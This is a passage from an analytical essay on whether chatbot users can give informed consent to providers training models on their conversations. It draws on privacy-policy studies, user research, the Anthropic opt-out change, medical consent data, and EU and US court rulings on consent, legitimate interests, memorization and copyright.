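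In the EU, a provider that relies on consent also cannot ask users to give up the right to withdraw, so it can only tell them honestly what withdrawal will achieve. The notice for the letter would need a passage such as: "You can change your mind at any time. We will then delete this conversation from our files, unless a court orders us to keep it, and leave it out of every model we train afterwards. Models we have already trained may still repeat parts of it until we retire them, no later than 18 months after their release." Someone who reads this knows how long her decision will bind her, which most users do not know now.

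A provider that intends to publish the weights could not honestly include the last sentence, because it cannot retire copies that other people hold. It would be asking for permission with no end date. Without a strong guarantee against memorization, a woman who understood that would have good reason not to share her sister's letter.

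## What people are told and what they understand

The provider could remove part of the woman's ignorance, the part Müller calls shallow opacity, by telling her what it knows in a way she will notice and understand. Studies of privacy policies and of users suggest that much of users' ignorance could be removed this way.

### What six companies disclose

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links to documents about its chatbot, and opened new accounts to see what else a user would come across. They collected 28 documents and sorted their contents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. A second member of the team checked each person's work.

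King and colleagues conclude that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default but typically exclude business customers' chats. The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Its written policies don't cover the question, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot that Amazon may keep conversations to improve its services, including AI models. Other companies write that they "may" train on chats, which the researchers take to mean that a company does so unless it rules it out.

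Every company appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chose 3 or 36 months. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for three years, detached from the user's account. Meta promised only that it would keep information for as long as it needed it.

Length is part of the problem. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, found that AI companies' policies are about 54 percent longer than those for ordinary software and require college-level reading. A determined reader could still finish one of OpenAI's, which averaged about 2,800 words, in a quarter of an hour. But she would miss a lot, because King and colleagues needed six documents to work out what OpenAI does with chats. Even from all 28 documents,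 she would not learn when the companies separate chats from users' identities, which the companies must know.

Policies also change quickly. Tao and colleagues found 22 versions of OpenAI's policy between February 2021 and June 2025, so some of the Stanford findings may be out of date. OpenAI still trains on data from personal accounts by default. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now describe filters for personal details, whereas only Microsoft specifically described them in the Stanford sample.

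### Anthropic's request to its users

Under an earlier policy, Anthropic did not train on people's chats unless they opted in, reported the material to the company, or had a conversation flagged for safety review. It announced a change on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, asking people with free and paid personal accounts to let it train on their new and resumed chats and coding sessions. If they agreed, it would keep that data for five years instead of 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the change was due to take effect on 28 September, but the company moved the date to 8 October. After that, people had to choose whether to allow training before they could continue using Claude.

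New users chose when they signed up, and existing users saw a pop-up. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a prominent black "Accept" button and a small training switch that was already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without turning the switch off agreed to training along with the new terms. Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair. The pop-up was better than a default that users never see, because it showed everyone the question, but its design favoured agreeing to training.

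The announcement told users that they could change the setting at any time, that deleting a chat would keep it out of future training, and that Anthropic used automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. A separate help page, *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, explains that switching training off does not affect models already trained or training already under way. Someone deciding whether to share a medical letter would want to know this before agreeing.

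The body of the announcement doesn't mention memorization. Anthropic's help page *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* comes closer. In August 2026 it stated that models "do not store text like a database" and that Anthropic trains Claude not to repeat personal data "incidentally captured in training data, even if prompted". A careful reader might infer that a model can capture personal data, but she would not learn how often it does or how often the safeguards fail.

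Anthropic could have told users more. Ahmed and colleagues notified the company of their *Harry Potter* result in September, before the deadline for users to choose. The woman could not have learned her own risk from that result, but it would have justified a plain warning that models can sometimes reproduce long passages of their training data.

Anthropic detaches chats from users' account identifiers before training on them. This protects users, but unless the company records which chats it selected, it may later be unable to tell a user whether it used her chats.

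### Finding and understanding the controls

Few people seem to turn training off. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7 percent had done so. Some of the others may be happy to contribute, but many may not know about the setting. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten people completed tasks with a chatbot whose privacy controls were in the profile menu, as in ChatGPT. None looked for the controls. When the researchers added a panel that displayed the training and memory settings, eight people explored them and five used at least one. A laboratory study of ten people can't establish how common this is, but the change in their behaviour suggests that leaving a hidden setting unchanged is poor evidence that someone approves of it.

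People who find the setting may not understand it. One user quoted in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) complained that OpenAI had replaced a label mentioning "model training" with "improve the model for everyone", and that the guides still used the old name. The new label describes a benefit instead of naming the activity, and King and colleagues think it is designed to make people feel guilty about refusing.

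Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support to imagine a chatbot with a particular privacy control. Each person rated four of nine controls. The option to delete data increased people's willingness to use the chatbot the most. The option to refuse training increased it less, and participants found that option hard to understand. The researchers had excluded anyone who twice failed to pick the correct definition of a control, so some people evidently knew what the option to refuse training was for without understanding how training worked. The participants' preference for deletion is also risky, because deleting a chat after a model has been trained on it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Many participants did, however, doubt that the controls would work as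 promised.

### What users think a chatbot remembers

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, most of them students, about features like ChatGPT's memory. Participants had four different pictures of how it worked:

- Some thought that the chatbot remembered things only within one conversation.
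- Some thought that remembering meant adding their chats to the training data.
- Some thought that the system picked out or summarized important points and stored them separately, which is closest to the truth.
- Some said they did not know. One participant, an AI researcher, had never used the feature.

People who think a chatbot forgets everything when a conversation ends may tell it too much. Those who confuse memory with training have a reasonable worry but may turn off the wrong setting.

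Zhang and colleagues don't report how many people held each view, and a small group of educated young people can't represent users in general. Some participants also used other chatbots, for which the first view may have been correct. The study shows that even people who might be expected to know better can have these misunderstandings.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the memories ChatGPT actually saved about its users. Eighty people, mostly from the United States and Europe, used their right under the GDPR to obtain their ChatGPT histories and donated them to the researchers. The histories of 65 of them contained 2,050 saved memories. For 96 percent of these memories, the researchers found no request from the user to remember anything. They judged that 28 percent of the memories contained personal data and 52 percent contained something about the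 user's mental life, such as a wish, an intention or a fear.

The 96 percent figure comes from a search for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory", which could miss requests worded differently. The examples the researchers give are all in English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. A language model, GPT-4o, identified the personal data, and its results matched those of human checkers only 74 percent of the time on average. Even with a generous allowance for error, the system had created most of the memories without being asked. About a third of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks.

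The chatbot might therefore save a note about the sister's illness without being asked. But memories are readable text, so even though the weights are opaque, the provider could show the woman each note as it is saved and ask whether to keep it.

### Why compulsory disclosure may not help

Lawmakers could respond by requiring companies to disclose more. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such laws tend to rest on three fallacies, each a failure to account for a gap between a law's promise and its results.

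The specification gap arises when the information a law requires cannot serve the law's purpose. A California law that took effect in 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, including whether it contains personal information. After companies objected to an early draft, legislators reduced the requirement from "a description" to "a high-level summary". OpenAI and Google have published brief, general statements, and Anthropic has published a more detailed one. Shen and colleagues find none of them specific enough to guarantee that personal data is protected. The woman would need to search the training data to find out whether a company had trained on her letter, and no current policy requires companies to provide a way to do this.

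The enforcement gap arises when nobody checks what companies disclose. Advocates of AI transparency often cite food labels as a model, but in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content. The federal agencies responsible for food labels later stopped doing random checks. California's AI law doesn't assign enforcement to a particular agency, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation.

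The impact gap is that even accurate disclosures may change nothing. American home buyers receive so many disclosure forms, about 50 for a federal home loan, that they struggle to see the risks. When food companies had to declare sesame, more products began to list it, because declaring too much was less risky for companies than declaring too little. An AI company could similarly protect itself by warning that any dataset may contain personal information. And if every good model is trained on much the same material, people who dislike the practice have no good alternative.

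Most of this evidence comes from food and mortgages, and the California law was too new for anyone to measure its effects. The argument is also stronger against publishing general summaries than against answering one user's question. A provider that keeps adequate records could tell a signed-in user whether it had selected her conversation, without revealing anything else about its data. Shen and colleagues would direct detailed disclosures mainly at journalists, academics and nonprofits, who could explain them to everyone else. These disclosures could help a user choose a provider, but they wouldn't tell her what had happened to her letter.

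### How well trial participants understand

Much consent in medicine looks poor beside medical ethics textbooks, just as consent to training may. *Participants' Understanding of Informed Consent in Clinical Trials over Three Decades* (Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 103 studies. The table gives its estimates of how many participants understood various parts of what they had agreed to.

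| Part of the consent | Participants who understood it |
|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Voluntary participation | 74.7% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Use of a placebo | 53.3% |
| Random assignment to treatments | 52.1% |

Only 54.9 percent of participants could name one risk, and understanding had not improved in 30 years. The studies tested understanding in different ways, so the figures are approximate. *The Reality of Informed Consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a later review, found less understanding, with only a small minority of patients understanding placebos, randomization or risks.

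Anyone who dismisses chatbot users' consent because the users can't explain memorization is therefore setting a higher standard than medicine usually meets. Either much of the consent given in clinical trials is invalid, or valid consent requires less understanding than Faden and Beauchamp think.

But trial participants have usually had a conversation with someone who asked them to take part. Even a volunteer who misunderstands randomization has decided to join a study, while a user who has never seen the training setting has made no decision about it. A default that nobody mentions is therefore worse than medical consent as doctors and researchers actually practise it. A pop-up with the switch already on is closer to a form that a patient signs in a hurry, but without a nurse to answer questions or an ethics committee that has reviewed the risks. A provider that asked a clear question and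 checked the answer, as in the notice for the letter, might do better than many trials on the point it checked.

### What surveys can settle

Suppose a large survey found that 40 percent of users knew that models can repeat training text. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, the other 60 percent could not have given informed consent to training on a sensitive letter, because they lacked a material fact. On Millum and Bromwich's more lenient account, some of them might have given valid consent if they knew what they were being asked and the provider had concealed nothing. We could not learn from the survey which account is right, or whether this woman understood, since she might be among the 40 percent.

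Surveys and interviews are better at testing the factual claims that companies rely on. If a provider defends its default by saying that users know about it, a representative survey could show that they don't. The user studies described here can't support precise claims of that kind, because they are small, rely on volunteers or involve imaginary products. They also recruited people as users, so they don't show what people like the sister know or would accept.

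People's answers to a direct question, such as Apple's prompt asking iPhone users about tracking, are stronger evidence of what they want than whether they leave a default setting alone. A provider could similarly show a random sample of users who have training switched on the known facts and the main unknowns, then ask whether they want to continue. If most said no, the provider could no longer claim that users who left the setting alone had agreed to training.

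## What courts and regulators have decided about consent and trained models

A survey could discredit a provider's claim that its users have agreed to training, but only a court or regulator can act on the result. European judges have said a lot about what makes consent informed, mostly in cases about cookies and telephone contracts. Companies that train models often avoid those rulings by arguing that they don't need consent. Judges and regulators disagree about whether a trained model still contains the data it learned from, which affects whether the woman's sister has any rights over the weights.

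### What people must know before they agree

Planet49, a German company, ran an online lottery. People who entered it saw a pre-ticked box that allowed the company to place cookies on their devices. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU Court of Justice held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because a user might not have noticed the box or read the text beside it. Clicking the button to enter the lottery was not consent to the cookies either.

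A company that relied on consent for training therefore couldn't treat a setting it had switched on itself as consent. By the same reasoning, clicking "Accept" in Anthropic's 2025 pop-up would probably not count as consent in the EU, because the training switch was already on.

The Court added that users must be able to work out easily the consequences of consenting. The missing facts the judges named were how long the cookies would operate and whether third parties could access them, both of which Planet49 knew. A literal reading of the requirement would go further and support Müller, because nobody can work out all the consequences of training.

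*Orange Romania* (2020) concerned a telephone company that kept copies of customers' identity documents. Its sales staff had ticked the consent box before customers signed, and anyone who refused had to say so on an extra form. The Court held that the company had to prove that customers had actively agreed after receiving clear information, and that a signed contract with a ticked box did not prove this. By this standard, a provider would have to show that it had informed the woman clearly before she agreed to training on the letter, but not that she had understood. This standard is closer to the "fair opportunity to understand" that some philosophers accept than to the substantial understanding that Faden and Beauchamp require.

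In 2020 the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators, issued guidelines listing the minimum a company must tell people when it asks for their consent. The company must say who it is, why it is carrying out each processing operation, what type of data it will use and that people can withdraw their consent. Where relevant, it must also mention automated decisions and the risks of sending data to countries with weaker protection. The list includes no other risks. A company that follows it mainly explains what it intends to do, whereas a doctor has to explain what could go wrong with surgery. The list therefore doesn't require a company to warn people that a model might memorize their data.

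The main issue about consent in *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023) was whether it was voluntary. Germany's competition authority had barred Meta from combining users' Facebook accounts with data from other websites and apps without their consent. The Court of Justice held that a dominant company can obtain valid consent, though its dominance weighs against finding that users consented freely. Users must be able to refuse data processing that the service doesn't need and still use the service. If necessary, the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without that processing. A chatbot that works equally well when users switch off training on their data would meet this condition.

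The 2025 ruling *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns explanation rather than consent. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used on her data. A complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might.

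A credit agency can check how a different figure would have changed its result by running the calculation again, but a provider would have to retrain its model to know exactly how it would have differed without the letter. The ruling therefore helps far more with inference opacity, the difficulty of explaining a particular output, than with training opacity.

American judges ask what a reasonable user would have understood. Google's notice for its Chrome browser said that Chrome would not send users' stored personal information to Google unless they turned on a feature called sync. Some users who had left sync off sued because Google had received data about their browsing anyway. Google replied that it collects such data whatever browser people use, and that its general privacy policy says so. The trial judge agreed with Google, but in *Calhoun v. Google* (2024) a federal appeals court reversed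 her decision. The appeals court said she should have asked whether a reasonable person reading Google's notices would think they were consenting to this collection, and that a reasonable person is not an expert on how browsers send data. In June 2025 the trial judge refused to let the users sue as a class because whether they had consented could differ from one user to the next.

None of these rulings covers facts that the company did not know. Google knew what Chrome sent, and the credit agency knew how it calculated its scores. The judges were addressing what Müller calls shallow opacity, and they required companies to end it. No court in these cases held that consent is invalid when a company can't predict a consequence, or that it is valid if the company admits that it can't.

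Courts can still apply the *Calhoun* test to what a provider does know. If a provider knows that its models sometimes repeat training text to strangers, but its notice mentions only "improving the model", a reasonable reader would be unlikely to think she was agreeing to that repetition. It is less clear whether the provider would also have to disclose that it doesn't know which texts its models will repeat.

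### The test for legitimate interests

A company that relies on legitimate interests has to satisfy three conditions, which the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set out:

1. The company, or a third party, pursues a legitimate interest.
2. It needs to process the personal data to achieve that interest.
3. The interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

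The first condition is easy to meet. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate. A chatbot company's interest in building a better model would very likely qualify.

The second condition is harder to meet for a company that trains on its own users' conversations. The Court observed that the tennis association could have asked its members first, which would have intruded on them less. A chatbot company can also ask its users, since they are already typing into its product. It could reply that too few would agree, or that those who agreed would be unrepresentative, but it would need evidence for either claim. A company that collects text from millions of websites can't realistically ask everyone mentioned there.

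The third condition depends largely on what people could reasonably expect. In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt*, the Court accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh the interests of Facebook users, because the processing was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it. The case was about tracking people across other websites and apps, but chatbot companies also describe training as "improving the product."

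The diagnosis is health data, a type of sensitive data that Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing unless a specific exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but legitimate interests is not. A provider could therefore satisfy all three conditions for most of the letter and still have no right to train on the diagnosis.

### Meta's victory in Cologne

In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the test to AI training. Meta planned to train its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, and a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the court to block the plan. The court refused on 23 May, and Meta began training four days later.

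The law firm Taylor Wessing summarizes the court's reasons. Meta had a real and clearly stated interest in developing an AI assistant. It had examined alternatives such as synthetic data (artificially generated text) and made a credible case that they would not work as well. When weighing Meta's interest against users' rights, the court considered that Meta removed direct identifiers and gave users an effective right to object before training started. The posts were also already public, so it would matter less if a model repeated them. Meta had told users about its plans on 26 June 2024, and the court thought they could expect training on anything they posted after that date.

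Article 9 allows a company to use sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court thought this covered anything users revealed about themselves in a public account or post. A post can also reveal the illness of someone else, who has made nothing public. In that case, the court said, the prohibition on using sensitive data has to be "activated", and it takes effect only when that person asks Meta to remove the information from the post or the training data.

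Suppose the woman had put her sister's letter in a public Facebook post. On the Cologne court's reasoning, Meta could have trained on the diagnosis until the sister objected, and she could not object to a post she had never seen. The UK Supreme Court criticized a similar rule in *Montgomery*, under which a doctor's duty to inform might arise only if the patient asked. The "activation" idea also fits awkwardly with *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt*. The Court of Justice said there that when a company collects data in bulk and can't separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies.

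The Cologne judges were not sure of their answer. They were deciding an urgent application, and they indicated that in a full trial they would refer the question about other people's data to the Court of Justice. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online. Meta's safeguards were modest. The company broke up names, phone numbers and similar details but did not obscure faces in photographs, and the court accepted only that these steps reduced the overall risk.

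The ruling gives chatbot providers some support for training on private conversations, because the judges suggested that users are more likely to expect training that improves the product they are using. But much of the court's reasoning depended on the posts being public, unlike a letter in a private chat.

### The EDPB's draft and the fine on OpenAI

The EDPB published its scraping guidelines on 7 July 2026 as a draft for consultation. They apply to private companies that collect text from other people's websites, or have someone collect it for them, to train generative AI. They would cover the letter if the sister had posted it on her blog, but not if the woman had pasted it into a chat, because the EDPB left companies' own data out of this draft.

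The draft treats legitimate interests as a possible basis for scraping and describes measures that could count in a company's favour. A company could exclude certain sources and types of data by default, avoid websites that clearly object, delete or anonymize personal data early, and make it easy for people to exercise their rights. It need not notify everyone individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB also counts measures against memorization and regurgitation as relevant safeguards, so a company that doesn't ask for consent still has to consider what its model will repeat. If it has never tested for memorization, it has a weaker case when a regulator weighs its interests against other people's.

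The EDPB is more cautious than the Cologne court about sensitive data. It draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 case in which the Court of Justice held that a search engine must respect the prohibition on processing sensitive data within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks this reasoning can be relevant when a company accidentally collects a small amount of sensitive data, provided that the company has taken steps to avoid collecting and spreading it. Regulators would have to decide case by case. A provider that invited people to discuss their health with its chatbot would have trouble arguing that it collected the resulting health data by accident.

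Italy's data protection authority had earlier been stricter. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine solely for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the training was lawful. Under the GDPR, one national regulator normally takes the lead on a company that operates across the EU, and OpenAI had established itself in Ireland during the Italian investigation.

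No general federal law in the United States requires a company to have a legal basis for training a model, so regulators have instead pursued companies that broke promises to their users. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it had accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models it had built with users' photos. That remedy is simple and effective for a small company with one product, but a regulator would find it much harder to demand the deletion of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use.

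### The proposed change to the GDPR

In Article 88c of a November 2025 proposal, the European Commission suggested amending the GDPR to let companies rely on legitimate interests for AI. The amendment is now Article 88bis in the text EU governments agreed in October 2026.

Supporters of the Commission's proposed change can point to the present confusion. An Italian regulator punished a company for training without an adequate legal basis, a German court let another company train on public posts, and the EDPB leaves much to individual assessment. With a clear rule, companies would know what the law allows, and adopting one would acknowledge that consent can't cover most training data. The Commission presented the change as a simplification that would keep a high level of protection, and its proposal included an unconditional right to object.

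The Austrian privacy organisation noyb disagrees with nearly all of this. In noyb's *AI* (2026), its founder, Max Schrems, calls the governments' text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The organisation has several objections:

- The text would presume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, when the company ought to have to show it.
- It would reach people who were never customers of an AI company, and information they typed into chats or social media many years ago.
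- Its safeguards add nothing, because it refers only to duties and a limited right to object that already exist.
- It would mainly benefit the large American companies that hold the most data, although its supporters present it as help for European business.

The first objection is the most serious. A company that fails to show it meets the three conditions now has no legal basis. If the law presumed they were met, the sister would have to explain why her situation was exceptional. The phrase "almost no limits", which Schrems also uses, is probably too strong, since a company would still have security and transparency duties, and Article 9 has its own rules for health data. But the Commission's proposal would also have loosened those rules for sensitive data that remains in training sets despite efforts to remove it.

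The proposal is not yet law. It came from a package called the Digital Omnibus, as did a separate amendment to the EU's AI Act that has been in force since July 2026. That amendment mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems and didn't decide whether companies may train on personal data without consent.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

Suppose the provider trained on the letter and has since deleted its copy. If the weights contain the sister's personal data, she can in principle demand to see it or have it erased, and the provider needs a legal basis for as long as it keeps the model. If they don't, her rights cover only the logs and training files, although she could still complain about anything the chatbot says about her.

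In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection regulator argued in a discussion paper that language models contain no personal data. Training splits text into tokens, and the weights record only relationships among those tokens, so the regulator thought the model stores no information about an individual as such. On this view, a person could have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself, and unlawful training would not make it unlawful to use the model later.

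This argument relies too heavily on how the model stores information. A compressed medical record doesn't contain readable sentences either, but it is still personal data. The regulator also argued that extracting training data usually takes too much effort to matter. That is a better argument, but it has to be tested for each model, and researchers have extracted long passages from some models with little effort. The regulator has reportedly since retreated from its view.

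In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely both that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data and that a user could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Under the opinion, regulators should consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. They should also look at how the company chose its data, how it trained the model and how well the model resisted attacks. The use of differential privacy counts towards a finding that the model is anonymous.

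The EDPB calls the permitted likelihood "insignificant" but gives no number. It is therefore unclear how to treat a passage that is very unlikely to appear in any one answer but likely to appear at least once in billions of them. Regulators will have to decide whether the limit applies to a single conversation or to the life of the product.

If a provider's documents don't show that it took effective steps to make its model anonymous, a regulator may conclude that the provider has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. If the training was unlawful, the regulator can fine the provider, order it to erase data or, in some cases, order it to erase the model.

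Whether information is personal can also depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded comments from shareholders and creditors could be personal data for the organisation that held the key to the code without necessarily being personal data for a consulting firm that received them. No judgment has yet settled whether this reasoning applies to weights. If it does, a model might contain the sister's data for the provider, which has the letter and can score it, but not for a company that only runs a copy.

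### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

Copyright owners have gone further than data subjects in litigating what a model contains. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I largely agreed with GEMA. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* explains that simple prompts had repeatedly produced identical or nearly identical lyrics, and that the judges concluded the model had memorized them.

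German copyright law treats any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if it can make the work perceptible, even indirectly. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a German site for legal scholarship, the court in *GEMA v. OpenAI* thought it irrelevant whether the weights held the lyrics as text or merely reflected them. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss firm MME (2026). HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

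The same court reached a similar result on 31 July 2026 against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. Suno did not dispute that it had trained on six well-known works, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA had entered the lyrics, the title and a style, without describing the melody, and received music recognizably close to the originals. It repeated the same prompt up to 176 times for a single work. The judges thought that repetition alone did not steer the outputs, and that the matches were too long and complex to be coincidences. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* expects the repetition to be a focus of any appeal.

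In its *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026), the Munich Regional Court I held that a model memorizes a work when its weights take over at least part of the content and not just general patterns, even if the copy is not exact. According to Conventus Law, Suno argued that its weights could not hold even 1 percent of its training data. That may well be true, but it shows only that the model hadn't memorized everything, and six famous songs would fit easily. The court rejected some of GEMA's claims but ordered Suno to pay the costs. The judgment is not final.

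Getty Images lost on a similar point in London a week before the first Munich ruling. It had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. During the trial Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The High Court rejected this argument because the model did not store the photographs and never had. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this question.

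The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. According to Mondaq, the evidence in the two cases differed markedly, and so does the legal meaning of reproduction. GEMA showed the Munich judges that the model could output the lyrics, whereas the London judge worked from the accepted position that the weights did not store Getty's images. The technical evidence contradicts both the claim that every model contains all its training data and the claim that no model contains any.

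American courts have not settled the matter, although more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI are pending. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect judges to find a copy inside a model only if the work is easy to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits, though he says he no longer has any clients.

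### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The Court of Justice now has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, published an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise it. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answer described a 25-metre pool and critics' worries, neither of which was in the article. Like Company sued Google under a special EU right for press publishers, not ordinary copyright.

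Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, delivered his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026) on 3 November. He recommends that the Court not answer the questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and the special right for press publications covers "online use", which he does not consider training to be. He adds, for completeness, that training reproduces protected works, but that EU law generally permits this under an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text to find patterns. Szpunar warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional.

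The Munich court had read the exception more narrowly in the *Suno* case. It accepted that a company may copy works to prepare and analyse them, but held that the exception doesn't cover works that remain in the weights afterwards. Szpunar's general rule leaves room for such an exception. If the Court follows his advice and declines to answer the training questions, the disagreement over memorized works will remain unresolved until another case. The judges have begun their deliberations, and his opinion does not bind them, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

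His main advice concerns articles that a chatbot looks up on the web while answering. A publisher can object if the chatbot got around a technical barrier such as a paywall, or if the answer copies the article's way of telling the story so closely that readers no longer need the original. The publisher can't object to a chatbot that merely reports the facts.

The sister's concern is the facts in her letter. She wrote it, so she probably owns the copyright and might have a claim if a model recited her sentences. If the model revealed her illness to a neighbour in different words, copyright would not help her. Data protection law would, because it protects information about a person however it is worded. It would also cover an invented detail about her illness, since the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. By contrast, a model that recited "Daddy Cool" would reproduce someone's song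 without revealing anything private about anyone.

Copyright and data protection law also set different thresholds. Lemley and Cooper predict that a court would find a copy of the letter in the weights only if someone could extract it without much trouble. Under Opinion 28/2024, the weights could contain the sister's personal data even if extracting it were difficult, as long as the chance of extraction was more than insignificant. A court could therefore find no infringing copy in a model that still contains personal data. *GEMA v. OpenAI* also doesn't prove that every model contains personal data.

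Proof is also harder for her. GEMA could type in its own lyrics and compare the results, and Suno admitted training on the songs. Like Company had no evidence that Google had trained on its articles, and Szpunar would dismiss its questions about training for that reason among others. The sister has no evidence either, and she doesn't know there is anything to look for. A regulator could help her more than a lawsuit could, because a regulator can demand the provider's training records.

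### Permission to train and permission to memorize

The Munich court also held that the songwriters had not implicitly agreed to what OpenAI did. According to the law firm CMS, the judges did not consider a model's memorization and reproduction of protected works a normal or expected use of them. Rijo reports that Szpunar likewise rejected Google's argument that a publisher who puts articles on the open web has implicitly licensed chatbots to reuse them.

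The Cologne court, by contrast, thought that Facebook users could expect Meta to train on their posts once it had announced its plans. But the two German courts were considering different acts. People may come to expect a company to train on their posts without knowing that the resulting model might recite them.

A user who deliberately turns on "Improve the model for everyone" has given permission for something, unlike a songwriter whose lyrics are on the internet. A court would have to decide how far that permission extends. If it asked what people normally expect, as the Munich judges did, it could hold that she had agreed to the training but not to a model that can repeat her sister's letter.
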